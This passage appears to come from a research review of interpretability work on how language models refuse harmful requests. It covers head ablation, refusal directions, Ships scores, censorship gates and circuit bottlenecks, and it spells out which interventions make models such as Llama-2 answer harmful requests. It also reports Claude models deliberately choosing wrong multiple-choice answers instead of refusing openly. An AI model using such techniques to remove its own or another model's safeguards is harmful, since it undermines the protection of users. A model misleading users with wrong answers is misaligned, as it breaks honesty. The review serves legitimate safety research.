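They then ran the model on a harmless request while patching in activity from a harmful one. Unsurprisingly, this had a strong effect at the object's position in early layers, where it in effect swaps "pie" for "bomb", and at the last position in late layers, where it swaps the output. It also had a strong effect at a formatting token just after the request, though that token has no obvious connection with harm. When they patched the residual stream there, the model refused to explain how to make a pie. Most of the effect came from heads in layers 5 to 10, and six heads stood out.

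Patching only those six had a weaker effect. The model offered to help, warned that it couldn't give a recipe with illegal ingredients, and started to describe the classic kinds of pie. When Arditi and Obeso doubled the six heads' contribution, the model refused outright. It also refused to explain how to make a teddy bear, on the grounds that this meant creating a living being.

Because these refusals were still about pies and teddy bears, Arditi and Obeso suggested that the model represents a task separately from whether the task is harmful. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because they patched the heads at one position and left the word "pie" intact at its own, where later heads could still read it. A head that copies the object of any request to the formatting token might have had the same effect by copying "bomb" there. However, the published refusals mention drugs, hate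 speech and fishing without a licence, but never a bomb or a gun, so the heads probably carried something more abstract than the object's name. Arditi and Obeso didn't examine the heads on ordinary text, so it isn't known whether they would carry the same signal while the model summarised a news report about a bombing.

### Sufficient but not necessary

A reader of the post asked whether suppressing the six heads would make the model answer harmful requests. Arditi and Obeso replied that they had tried ablating the heads, and had also tried replacing their outputs with those from a harmless request. The model still refused strongly both times. They concluded that the heads were sufficient to cause a refusal but not necessary, and that other pathways must also trigger it. (The reply gives no figures, so this is an informal result.)

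*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains this kind of asymmetry with logic gates. Suppose component C activates when either A or B is active. Switching on A is enough to activate C, but switching off A doesn't stop C if B is still active. If C needed both A and B, switching off either would stop it, and switching on only one would do nothing. Llama-2's refusals behave more like the first case, with the six heads as A and unidentified components as B.

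The routes don't have to be separate circuits, though. Suppose the model refuses when its total evidence of harm reaches 1, and that on a harmful request the six heads supply 0.8 and everything else supplies 1.2. Removing the heads leaves 1.2, so the model still refuses. Patching the heads into a harmless request supplies only 0.8, which is too little, but doubling their contribution supplies 1.6, which is enough. This fits the hesitant reply about pies better than a strict either-or gate does. Alternatively, backup heads may take over when the six are removed. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

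Another result hints that the routes converge. Arditi and Obeso computed an early version of the refusal direction by averaging the difference between the six heads' outputs on harmful and harmless requests. Subtracting this direction from the residual stream could suppress a refusal, even though ablating the heads could not. Ablation removes only what the six heads write, but subtraction also offsets what other components write along the same direction.

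Later work found that other models also tend to keep refusing when heads are removed. In *Attention Is Where You Attack*, Srivastava and Panda (2026) removed up to 20 heads from each of three models. Each model had refused 39 to 50 requests, and at most one of those refusals per model turned into an answer. This is consistent with parallel routes to refusal, but they had chosen heads that attend strongly to the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), so those heads may never have mattered much for refusing. They also didn't examine the heads on ordinary text.

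Patching also tends to make a circuit look more specialised than it is, because it detects only components that respond to the *difference* between two prompts. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, patching between a sentence about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden finds components that distinguish the two, but misses those that detect that the answer should be a country. Arditi and Obeso kept "Tell me how to make a" constant, so their method couldn't find heads that respond to a request for instructions, even if refusal depends heavily on them.

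### The Ships score

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) reported a seemingly opposite result in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*. When they ablated a single head in the same Llama-2 model, the model went from answering almost no harmful requests to answering most of them.

To choose which head to ablate, they devised the Safety Head ImPortant Score, or Ships. For a harmful request $q$ and a head $h$, the score is

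$$\mathrm{Ships}(q,h) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(q;\theta)\,\|\,p(q;\theta \setminus h)\big)$$

where $p(q;\theta)$ is the intact model's probability distribution over the next token and $p(q;\theta \setminus h)$ is the distribution after ablating the head. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the second distribution departs from the first. Since the intact model nearly always refuses, Zhou and colleagues reason that any departure suggests a shift towards answering. The score is also cheap. It took them 6 hours of computing on one processor, compared with an estimated 850 for methods that generate full replies.

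The score is weak because it treats any departure as a shift towards answering. Suppose the model opens a refusal with "I" 90% of the time and "Sorry" 10% of the time, and ablating a head reverses those figures. The score is about 1.76, which is large, even though the model refuses just as often. A head that matters for reading any text would also score highly, even if it has no specific role in safety, because the formula doesn't subtract the head's effect on harmless requests.

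Zhou and colleagues therefore tested the chosen heads by generating replies. For each request in three public collections, they ablated the head with the highest score. The average share of harmful responses rose from 0.04 to 0.64 in Llama-2 and from 0.27 to 0.55 in Vicuna-7b, a chat model that another group built from the same base model.

In these figures, the head can differ from one request to the next. To find heads that matter across requests, the researchers devised a second version of the score. They recorded the model's final internal states for a collection of requests, extracted the main patterns in how the states vary, and measured how far ablating a head rotated those patterns. In Llama-2, ablating only the highest-ranked head raised the share of harmful responses by 0.63 on one collection and 0.58 on another. Most of the other heads had a negligible effect.

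Zhou and colleagues then tested Llama-2 on five sets of short-answer questions covering reading comprehension, inference, common sense and science. Scores fell only slightly after the ablation, and the researchers concluded that the head is "primarily responsible for safety". They also compared the ablated model with models compressed by general methods that delete parameters. The ablated model usually scored higher, but the comparison is lenient because the ablation changed only about 0.006% of the parameters.

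Removing a head can easily leave scores steady on a handful of tests even if the head matters for other tasks. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, removing five heads from Llama 3.1 8B cut its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 78.5% to 30.1% but lowered its general-task score by only 1.1 points. Zhou and colleagues ran five tests, none of which covered mathematics, programming or extended writing. They also didn't examine what the head attends to or writes on ordinary text.

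Some of their other results suggest that these heads are general-purpose. When they ablated more than about three heads together, the model sometimes produced nonsense, so the group evidently supports fluent writing. When they gave the chat model its base model's attention weights, it refused almost as reliably as before. Safety training had therefore changed little in the heads that refusal depended on.

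Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna also share many of their ten highest-scoring heads. Two random sets of ten from 1,024 heads would share about 0.1 heads on average, so the overlap isn't chance. Zhou and colleagues infer that pretraining shapes the mechanisms for safety. That may be right, but both models started from the same weights, so heads that matter for reading any text would also score highly in both.

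### Why the two studies disagree

The most important difference seems to be the kind of ablation. Zhou and colleagues either flattened a head's attention, so that it copied equally from every earlier token, or shrank the head's output almost to nothing. The large effects in Llama-2 came from flattening. When the researchers chose one to five heads for a whole collection, flattening raised the share of harmful responses by 0.58 to 0.72, while shrinking changed it by no more than 0.03.

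Shrinking is much closer to what Arditi and Obeso did, and it gave much the same result. But the top ten heads were almost entirely different for the two kinds of ablation, so their results don't compare the same heads. The contrast between flattening and shrinking was also weaker in Vicuna, where the average increases were 0.11 and 0.33 from flattening and 0.13 and 0.08 from shrinking.

Zhou and colleagues take the contrast to mean that these heads extract crucial information from the request, and that redundancy may hide a head's importance when its output is only shrunk. But a flattened head still writes to the residual stream, and its output is now a blend of every token so far, which could disrupt later components. Llama-2's highest-ranked head is in one of the earliest layers, before those where Arditi and Obeso found theirs, so the blend reaches much of the model's later computation.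 Flattening therefore shows that a malfunctioning head can prevent a refusal, but not that the model needs the head to refuse.

Shrinking heads had a larger effect when the researchers chose them separately for each request. Shrinking one head raised the share of harmful responses by 0.07 or less, but shrinking four raised it by 0.24 on one collection and 0.45 on the other. We would expect the damage to grow with the number of heads if refusal ran through parallel routes.

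The prompt format matters too. Arditi and Obeso used Llama-2's official chat template. Zhou and colleagues mostly used plain "query" and "answer" labels, because they wanted to avoid cues that the model had learned during safety training. When they switched to the official template with a default system prompt, the intact model gave no harmful responses, and the ablated one gave them to just over 0.3 of requests. The effect survived but was about half as large. One possible reason is that Arditi and Obeso's six heads act at a token that the plain format lacks. If one route to refusal runs through that token, removing the template weakens the route before anyone ablates a head. (Arditi and Obeso did find four of their heads again under other templates, though only in preliminary tests.)

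The two groups also measured refusal differently. Arditi and Obeso chose their heads by the first token of the reply and then read sample replies. Zhou and colleagues searched each reply for telltale phrases, and their list includes "However" and "responsible" as well as "I cannot". Among replies without these phrases, they counted very short or repetitive ones as harmless and the rest as harmful. A fluent but useless reply from a disrupted model would count as a harmful response, and a dangerous reply containing "However" would count as a refusal. It's hard to say which error is more common, but the first would exaggerate the effect of flattening.

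### Strengthening refusal heads and safety neurons

Researchers can also test a component by strengthening it. Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, permanently strengthened selected parts of six open models by rescaling their weights. To select the parts, they used 51 pairs of prompts that differ by one word, such as a request to make a "bomb" and a request to make a "model". Detection heads are the heads whose attention from the last token of the prompt increases most when the harmful word replaces the harmless one.

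To find refusal heads, the researchers compared the residual stream while the model wrote a refusal with the residual stream while it wrote a helpful reply. The average difference at each layer gives a refusal direction. They scored each head by its average projection onto that direction while the model replied to harmful prompts, and selected the highest-scoring heads. They scored MLP neurons in the same way and called the highest-scoring ones safety neurons.

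This rule can select general-purpose components. A refusal differs from a set of instructions in style as well as purpose, so a head that helps write any apologetic first-person prose could score well. The score also doesn't measure what the head writes during helpful replies, so a head that writes along the direction all the time would qualify.

Chu and colleagues showed that the detection heads affect the refusal heads. They replaced the detection heads' output on a harmful prompt with their output on the matching neutral one. In five of the six models, this closed 20 to 35% of the gap in what the refusal heads contribute. Patching the harmful output into the neutral prompt closed 39 to 71% of it. Adding the signal had more effect than removing it, an asymmetry that Arditi and Obeso also saw. In the sixth model, Llama-3, the figures were only 1% and 18%.

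The main intervention doubled the output of the top 3% of detection heads and refusal heads. In some models, it also multiplied the output of the top 1% of safety neurons by 1.5. The researchers then tested each edited model with adversarial prompts optimised against it. Safe responses rose from 43.2% to 69.7% on average, with gains ranging from 8 percentage points in Guanaco (10% to 18%) to 40 in Qwen2.5 (30% to 70%).

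The reported side effect is an average drop of 1.7% on four tests of knowledge and reasoning, although the scores in the paper's table average to a drop of about 2.0 points. Some losses were larger, such as Qwen2.5's 7.7-point drop on questions about everyday physical situations. Llama-2's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts what comes next, rose from 11.6 to 18.4 on encyclopedia text. On harmless prompts that look harmful, five of the models refused more often, and Mistral's refusal rate rose from 32% to 48%. Llama-2 refused slightly less often.

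Chu and colleagues don't report a comparison with random components for these losses. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes one for a related method, which amplifies safety heads while counteracting heads that promote continuing the text. In Qwen2.5, the method lowered the score on a test of following instructions by 10.9 points, and the same procedure with random heads lowered it by 7.4. In Llama-2, the score fell by 1.8 points with the selected heads and 2.8 with random ones. Much of the loss may therefore come from amplifying any heads at all.

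Chu and colleagues did examine their heads on ordinary prompts, in three of the models. They measured how much the heads contributed to the refusal direction at the last token of each prompt. For refusal heads, the results were:

| Prompts | Llama-2 | Guanaco | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.235 | 0.425 | 0.976 |
| Harmless prompts that look harmful | 0.145 | 0.173 | 0.356 |
| Easy neutral prompts | 0.148 | 0.140 | 0.259 |
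| Difficult exam questions | 0.119 | 0.096 | 0.066 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.117 | 0.084 | −0.054 |

Harmful requests produce the strongest signal in every model, so the heads aren't simply responding to difficult or unusual input. But they also produce some signal on other prompts. In Llama-2, the signal on easy neutral prompts is 63% as strong as on harmful requests. The measurement covers only one direction in the residual stream, and a head can write in many others. What these heads write in those directions on a mathematics problem, and whether the answer depends on it, is unknown.

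### What the label "safety head" means

Chu and colleagues' study is the only one of these that records what the heads do on ordinary prompts, and it measures only their refusal signal. In the other studies, "safety head" describes how researchers found the head and doesn't show that the head does nothing else.

Researchers identify refusal heads in very different ways. Srivastava and Panda's heads attend to the system prompt, which can also contain instructions unrelated to refusal, such as to answer in French. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) defines a reasoning model's refusal heads as those that attend strongly to an empty reasoning section when the request is harmful. *Spot Risks Before Speaking! Unraveling Safety Attention Heads in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) selects heads whose activity lets a simple classifier separate harmful inputs from harmless ones. A head that recognises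 weapons in any picture might pass that test. Removing a few of these heads left the model's general ability intact, but removing 64 damaged it badly. That would be good evidence that the heads also serve general functions if removing 64 random heads did less damage.

Heads chosen by the same rule can do different jobs. Deng and colleagues chose heads in Llama-2 and Qwen2.5 whose removal made the models comply more often with a certain type of adversarial prompt. They then gave the models a task in which the correct reply was a word of acceptance for harmful requests and a word of refusal for harmless ones. When they removed the heads' contribution in Llama-2, the share of harmful requests that it classified correctly fell from 89.0% to 51.5%. If the heads only pushed the model towards words of refusal, removing them should have made the correct reply to harmful requests more likely. These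 heads therefore seem to help Llama-2 recognise harm even when the right response isn't to refuse, which makes them shared components in at least this narrow sense.

In Qwen2.5, removing the heads did not affect performance on the task. Amplifying them fivefold cut classification accuracy from 97.1% to 44.6%, apparently because the model refused where it should have accepted. Deng and colleagues conclude that these heads mainly control refusal. They are perhaps the best candidates for dedicated refusal heads in these studies, but the task involves only judgments about harm, and the researchers didn't examine what the heads do on ordinary text.

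## Whether a small gate connects recognition to refusal

*How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) proposes that a small part of a language model connects recognising a harmful request to refusing it. In this account, an attention head partway through the network (the gate) responds to sensitive content and starts a signal, which later heads (the amplifiers) strengthen until the model refuses. This is a concrete version of the thin-gate reading, and researchers can test it by changing the gate and measuring the effect on the later heads and the reply.

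### Recognising harm without refusing

The reason to look for a gate is that a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied this in Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of the user's instruction and again at the last template token before the reply. At each position, they averaged it over harmful requests that the model refused and over harmless requests that it answered. For any other request, with internal state $h$, they then computed which average it was closer to:

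$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{answered harmless}})$$

Here cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones.

The model's mistakes are the informative cases. At the end of the instruction, harmful requests that the model later answered were mostly closer to the harmful average, and harmless requests that it later refused were mostly closer to the harmless one. At the last template token, requests instead grouped by whether the model refused them, though in Llama-2 this happened only in later layers. The models thus seem to represent harm by the end of the instruction and determine whether to refuse a few tokens later. When Zhao and colleagues left out the template tokens after the instruction, Llama-3 refused 59% of harmful requests instead of 96%, and the other two models also refused less often.

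The template tokens can get information about the request only through attention heads, so some of the heads that carry it are natural candidates for a gate.

Zhao and colleagues also computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction at the last template token. In Llama-2, their cosine similarity was only about 0.1. Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests, so the researchers distinguished them with a reversed task like the one Deng and colleagues gave Llama-2, in which the correct answer was "Certainly" if a request could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction left it at "No", and subtracting that direction tended to produce "Certainly". One would expect this if the refusal direction mostly carries the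 wording of a refusal.

The test is good evidence that models can use their representation of harm for something other than refusing. It is harder to tell whether a small link connects that representation to refusal. When Zhao and colleagues trained models on 50 to 400 examples of complying with harmful requests, the models began to comply with new ones, but their representation of harm hardly changed. The training may have broken a link between recognition and refusal. However, the researchers report that the refusal representation also hardly changed, so the training may instead have changed something that comes after both representations.

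Recognition and response are also separate in political censorship. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal state, to separate politically sensitive questions about China from matched questions on other subjects. The probes did this perfectly in all nine models, but that is weak evidence of recognition. In Qwen3-8B, probes were just as accurate at separating food from technology, and even at reproducing randomly shuffled labels, because 48 examples with thousands of dimensions each are easy to divide in any way. In a harder test, probes trained on five political topics and tested on a sixth were 94% to 100% accurate in the eight models tested.

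Even so, the models responded very differently, which shows that recognition alone doesn't determine the response. Frank reports that among 128 answers in Chinese from four models, 94% of Qwen2.5-7B's contained propaganda and 88% of GLM-4-9B's were accurate.

### Four tests for a gate

To find what turns recognition into refusal, Frank ran four tests on Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B, using 120 pairs of prompts for each. Each pair matched a sensitive prompt with a control of the same structure. For Qwen the prompts were political. For example, "What happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989?" was paired with a question about the Berlin Wall.

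Output attribution measures how strongly each head pushes the next word towards a refusal. Let $x_h$ be what head $h$ writes at the last prompt token and $u_t$ the vector that the model uses to score token $t$. With $R$ a set of refusal words and $a$ the first word of the model's answer to the control, the score is, apart from a rescaling step,

$$\Delta_h = d \cdot \left(x_h^{\text{sensitive}} - x_h^{\text{control}}\right), \qquad d = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} u_r - u_a$$

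On an initial set of 24 pairs, Qwen's highest-scoring head was in its last layer. The head later identified as the gate, head 17 in layer 17, ranked 149th of 1,152 on that set and 292nd on the full set of 120 pairs.

In the directional intervention, Frank reversed each candidate head's output along the direction that distinguishes sensitive prompts from controls, and measured how much this raised the probability of the control's answer after the sensitive prompt. In Qwen, a head in layer 22 had the largest effect, closing 8.8% of the gap between the two prompts. The head later identified as the gate ranked sixth, at 1.8%.

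The ten Qwen heads with the largest effects then went through interchange, which is another name for activation patching. Let $\ell(p)$ be the average negative log-probability of the control's answer after prompt $p$, so that a high value means the model finds that answer unlikely. With $s$ the sensitive prompt and $c$ the control, the two scores are

$$N_h = \frac{\ell(s) - \ell(s;\, h \leftarrow c)}{\ell(s) - \ell(c)}, \qquad S_h = \frac{\ell(c;\, h \leftarrow s) - \ell(c)}{\ell(s) - \ell(c)}$$

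where $h \leftarrow c$ means that the head has its activity from the control run, and each numerator and denominator is an average over all pairs. Necessity, $N_h$, is the share of the gap that closes when the sensitive prompt gets the head's control activity. Sufficiency, $S_h$, is the share that opens when the control gets the head's sensitive activity. Frank treats a head with both as a possible trigger, and one with necessity but little sufficiency as a possible amplifier.

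The last test was to set the gate's output to zero and repeat the output attribution for several later heads. If those heads depend on the gate, they should push less strongly towards refusal without it.

| Model | Candidate gate | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Layer 17, head 17 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | Layer 13, head 7 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
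| Gemma-2-2B | Layer 13, head 2 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

The percentages are small, but in Qwen at least they are unlikely to be due to chance. Frank randomly flipped the signs of the results 10,000 times, and no run gave a combined score as high as the real one. But Frank tested only ten of Qwen's heads with interchange, so a stronger trigger could exist among the rest.

In a small check on 20 pairs, knocking out Qwen's gate weakened the later heads by 10.5% on average. As a baseline, knocking out ten random heads at similar depths weakened them by 3.9% on average, and by 7.7% for the most disruptive of the ten. The gate stands out, but not by a huge margin. In each model, one later head also pushed harder towards refusal after the gate was knocked out. In Phi this was the head that Frank elsewhere calls the top amplifier, which fits poorly with the idea that the gate drives it.

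A more serious concern is that the interchange score depends on the probability of the control's answer, and the control is about a different subject. If a head passes information to later layers about which event a question concerns, replacing its activity with that from the Berlin Wall question should make an answer about the Berlin Wall more likely, whether or not the head contributes to refusal. This matters most for Qwen, which rarely refused the political questions. Automated judges counted 9 refusals in 120 answers, eight of them about Tiananmen Square. (Two people who rated a separate set of answers counted 22 and 44.) Most of Qwen's gap must therefore come from something other than refusal, either political slant or differences in subject. The knockout test is more relevant to refusal because it measures the push towards refusal words.

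### Why a weak head can still be a trigger

A head can be a trigger even if it accounts for less than 1% of the output attribution, because output attribution counts only what a head adds directly to the scores of words. Suppose the gate writes 1 unit along a direction that has no effect on any word's score. Five later heads read that direction, and each adds 2 units in favour of "Sorry" in response. The output attribution is 0 for the gate and 10 for the later heads combined, even though removing the gate would remove all 10 units.

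Some of the Qwen results are consistent with this explanation. Among heads up to layer 17, the gate makes the second-largest contribution to the direction that separates sensitive prompts from controls, though its role is minor at the end of the network. It also attends to the sensitive words, whereas the amplifiers attend mostly to formatting and position tokens. The gate could therefore be detecting the topic and passing a signal to the amplifiers. Zhao and colleagues found that requests group by refusal at the formatting tokens.

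In the illustration, the gate controls everything, but interchange on Qwen's real gate closes only about a ninetieth of the gap. If this head is a trigger, it must be one of many, or other components must account for most of the effect.

### What happens to the replies

The effect on actual refusals is smaller still. In an automated test on Phi, the model refused 30 of 30 harmful requests, and it refused all 30 again after Frank ablated the gate. Human raters then scored a separate set of replies, with 33 for each condition:

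| Heads changed in Phi-4-mini | Refusals out of 33 |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| The gate alone | 32 |
| Five heads in layer 13 | 30 |
| Seven heads in layer 16 | 30 |
| Ten heads across several layers | 8 |
| A mixed group of 26 heads from earlier work | 14 |

Changing ten well-chosen heads across layers had a large effect, but changing the gate or its neighbours had little or none. This resembles the Llama-2 result in which six heads could cause refusals but weren't needed for them. It also fits the view that the link is redundant. The idea of a thin gate could still be right only if the link consists of several heads that can replace one another. The comparison didn't include random groups of ten heads, so some of the drop could come from general disruption. In Gemma, a broad intervention on the candidate heads reduced refusals only from 30 of 30 to 29 of 30.

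Larger models seem to depend even less on any one head. Frank compared four pairs of smaller and larger models from the same families, and in every pair the strongest directional intervention had less effect in the larger model. The reduction ranged from a factor of about 1.3 between Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B to more than 50 between the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Interchange worked better at this scale, and the selected heads in nine other models reached necessity scores of 1.0% to 4.7%. But no knockout test was run on those models, and the choice of head could be unstable. In Llama-3.2-3B, the best candidate moved from layer 13 to layer 27 when the number of prompt pairs rose from 16 to 120.

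Attention heads are also only part of the route from recognition to refusal. MLP blocks account for about 23% of Qwen's direct attribution on the full set of political prompts and about 61% on prompts about a single topic, and Frank hasn't yet broken the MLP contribution down into features. The link may not need attention heads, since Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, found a shared refusal direction in models without them and an equally usable one in the MLP outputs of transformers.

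Frank wrote both papers alone, so a replication by another group would be valuable, especially if it used harmful requests in all three models and scored the replies as well as the internal signals.

### A narrow channel at one layer

Refusal might still pass through a narrow channel even if no single head controls it. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, looked for one in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They treated the model as a network in which each edge carries one component's output to a later component. They then compared a normal run on harmful requests with a corrupted run, in which they removed the refusal direction throughout the model. The aim was to find a small set of edges that could rebuild the refusal signal at layer 15 if only those edges kept their normal values. If $m$ is the strength of that signal, summed over the prompt's tokens, the score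 for a set of edges $C$ is

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C \text{ only}) - m(\text{corrupted})}{m(\text{normal}) - m(\text{corrupted})}$$

A connected set of 699 edges, out of 260,956, scored 98.8% on 64 new requests. That is about 0.27% of the edges.

This circuit is very sparse, partly because of the comparison. Both runs use the same harmful request, and removing the refusal direction may not stop the model from reading it. Edges that carry the same information in both runs, such as what the request is about, can therefore be left out of the set without lowering the score. The 699 edges are enough to rebuild the refusal signal in a model that otherwise still works, but they don't fully explain how the model gets from the words of a request to that signal. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu give a similar warning.

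They then tested how much of the edges' effect on refusal passes through the refusal direction. They ablated a larger set, the 3,000 highest-ranked edges, and measured the log-odds of refusal at the end of the prompt (positive values favour refusing). The average fell from 4.9 in the intact model to −9.7, while ablating random sets of the same size left it above 4.5. Next, with the 3,000 edges still ablated, they restored only one number at each prompt token, the normal value of the layer-15 state along the refusal direction. The log-odds rose to 4.1, recovering 94% of the loss.

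Nearly everything these edges contributed to refusal reached the later layers along one direction, which is consistent with a narrow link between recognition and output. The result is less surprising because the researchers had ranked the edges by their effect on this direction and ablated them by substituting values from a run without it. They also tested restoration only on the log-odds, not on full replies.

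A separate comparison gives more support to the idea of a bottleneck. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu built one circuit in two halves that meet at layer 15, and another that runs from input to output with no planned meeting point. The two-part circuit needed 10,699 edges to do about as well as a connected direct circuit of 21,605. When only the edges of the two-part circuit kept their normal values, the model refused 91% of harmful requests, compared with 98% when intact and 31% without the refusal direction. With a direct set of the same number of edges, it refused 52%. However, the two halves connect through the model's entire state at layer 15, which holds far more than the refusal direction.

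Most of those 10,699 edges come after layer 15. The part of the model that turns the channel's signal into a refusal appears to be much larger than the part that rebuilds the signal, although the researchers caution against comparing edge counts when the targets differ.

They also studied sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and found no comparable bottleneck. An instruction to be sycophantic made the model favour flattering answers. Replacing only the part of the internal state along the sycophancy direction removed 30% of this shift, while replacing the whole state removed 81%. Refusal may therefore be unusually compact among the traits that researchers can steer with a single direction.

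### Which blocks write the refusal direction

Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, asked which parts of a model build the refusal direction. They used Gemma-2-2B, Phi-4-mini, Qwen3-4B and Mistral-Small-3.2, and treated each whole attention or MLP block as one component. In each model they found the layer where removing the direction did most to prevent refusals. They then removed it from the outputs of the earlier blocks instead, and stopped doing this, one block at a time, for blocks that made little difference. Removing the direction from only the remaining 28 to 48% of the earlier blocks kept 88 to 101% of the effect.

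Siu and colleagues measured each block's contribution by taking the difference between its average outputs on harmful and harmless prompts, projecting it onto the refusal direction, and expressing the result as a share of the whole direction. In all four models, attention blocks had the largest single shares. MLP blocks had smaller shares, spread over more layers, and two of those in Qwen3-4B contributed in the opposite direction. These results don't establish that attention contributes most of the direction overall, because the researchers selected more MLP blocks than attention blocks in every model (eight and two in Mistral), and the selected blocks together account for only 50 to 63% of the direction. The rest comes from blocks that each contributed too little to be selected.

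The location of the attention signal partly agrees with Frank's account. In Phi, the candidate gate is in layer 13, and that layer's attention block responds very differently to harmful and harmless prompts. In Gemma, however, the refusal direction is most effective at the *input* to layer 13, before the candidate gate in that layer acts. The direction at that point can't depend on the gate, so the Gemma head can at most use a refusal signal that already exists.

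There is also more redundancy than the sparse sets suggest. When the researchers started with all the candidate blocks, leaving out any single one made almost no difference. Removing the direction only from the blocks outside the final set still produced 35% of the full effect in Qwen3-4B and 18% in Mistral, but less than 4% in the other two models. The link between recognition and refusal therefore appears narrower in some models than in others.

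### Whether the link serves only refusal

These results make a sparse link plausible, and they fit a thin gate better than a large set of dedicated components. But sparsity doesn't show that the link is specific to refusal, and none of the studies rules out that the same heads, edges or blocks also help the model with ordinary tasks.

The best sign of specificity is that Qwen's gate attends to the sensitive words in a political question but to punctuation in the matching control. However, Frank didn't examine the gate on translations or summaries of the same political subjects, which would show whether it responds to the need for a guarded answer or just to the topic. Frank also didn't measure whether the model got worse at anything else without the gate.

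The evidence on whole blocks leans towards sharing. Siu and colleagues found that MLP blocks write towards the refusal direction about as strongly on harmless prompts as on harmful ones, while on harmless prompts the attention blocks' contribution shifts towards zero or against that direction. They suggest that the MLPs supply a constant push towards refusal and attention adjusts it. The MLPs could also be writing something the model needs on every prompt that happens to overlap with the refusal direction. Each block contains many heads or thousands of neurons, so neither pattern identifies a part with only one function.

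Siu and colleagues also measured how their interventions affected other abilities. In Phi, removing the refusal direction from every earlier block lowered accuracy by 22 points on a test of general knowledge and 28 points on school mathematics. Limiting the intervention to the selected blocks, and to about half of the dimensions in each, reduced those losses to 2.0 and 1.4 points. In the other models, both versions lowered accuracy by 3 points or less. The researchers conclude that the smaller intervention isolates something specific to refusal. That may be true of the signal, but they removed only one direction from each block's output, so the test doesn't show whether the blocks themselves are dedicated to refusal. The large losses in Phi also suggest that other blocks use the same direction for knowledge or arithmetic.

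Political censorship gives a clearer case of overlap. When Frank removed the political-sensitivity direction from four models, three gave accurate answers, but the fourth substituted wrong historical events in 72% of its answers. In that model, the direction seems to be tied to factual knowledge as well as censorship. Frank's results also call for caution about a general refusal gate. The directions for political sensitivity and for harmful requests were almost unrelated in models from three companies, with a cosine similarity of about 0.05, but closely aligned in a model from a fourth company, at 0.93. A gate that Frank found with political questions might therefore play little part in refusing requests for weapons or malware.

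The evidence that refusal shares components with other behaviors is better for recognition than for output. The harmfulness direction that Zhao and colleagues found also controls how a model answers a direct question about harm, so the model can use it without refusing. This matches the earlier evidence that features for ordinary concepts feed the harmful-request features. For output, nobody has checked whether the amplifiers also strengthen signals for other kinds of answer. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu came closest to a direct comparison by tracing both refusal and sycophancy in the same model, but they don't report how many edges the two sets of circuits share.

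## How answer-selecting heads come to withhold an answer

A more direct way to look for sharing is to start with components whose ordinary function researchers already understand, then see how a harmful request affects them. Researchers at Anthropic did this in November 2025 with the attention heads that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to answer multiple-choice questions. They paired each of 129 two-choice questions with a statement that the user intended to do harm. The model answered every question correctly without the statement, but only 62 (48.1%) when the statement came before the question.

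The model withheld the right answer from the user by choosing the wrong letter rather than openly refusing. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models*, found the same behaviour in Claude Sonnet 3.7. They note that Claude often refuses such questions outright unless the format requires it to answer with a letter, so the wrong answers seem to appear mainly when it can't refuse in the ordinary way.

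A score of 48.1% on two-choice questions is close to the 50% expected from guessing, whereas a model that always picked the wrong answer would score 0%. The score is therefore a first hint that something disrupts the choice, although the model could also be consistently withholding the answer on about half of the questions.

### How the heads normally find the answer

Attribution graphs leave out the step that selects the correct option. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) recovered much of this step by splitting attention scores into contributions from features.

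To compute a score, a head compares two positions. The query position is the one the model is currently processing, such as the place where it is about to write a letter. The key position is one the head might copy from, such as the end of an answer option. The head combines the residual streams at the two positions using a fixed matrix, $W_{QK}$. Since a dictionary re-expresses each residual stream as a sum of features, the score splits into one term for every pair of features:

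$$s(q,k) = x_q^{\mathsf{T}} W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i^{(q)}\, a_j^{(k)} \left(d_i^{\mathsf{T}} W_{QK}\, d_j\right) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

Here $a_i^{(q)}$ is the activity of feature $i$ at the query position, $a_j^{(k)}$ is the activity of feature $j$ at the key position, and $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the vectors those features write. The term in brackets is the head's weight for the pair. When both features are active, a positive weight raises the score and a negative weight lowers it. The error terms cover what the dictionary doesn't capture.

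*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) also scores features in query-key pairs. Similarly, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) found in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* that high attention scores arise when query and key features align.

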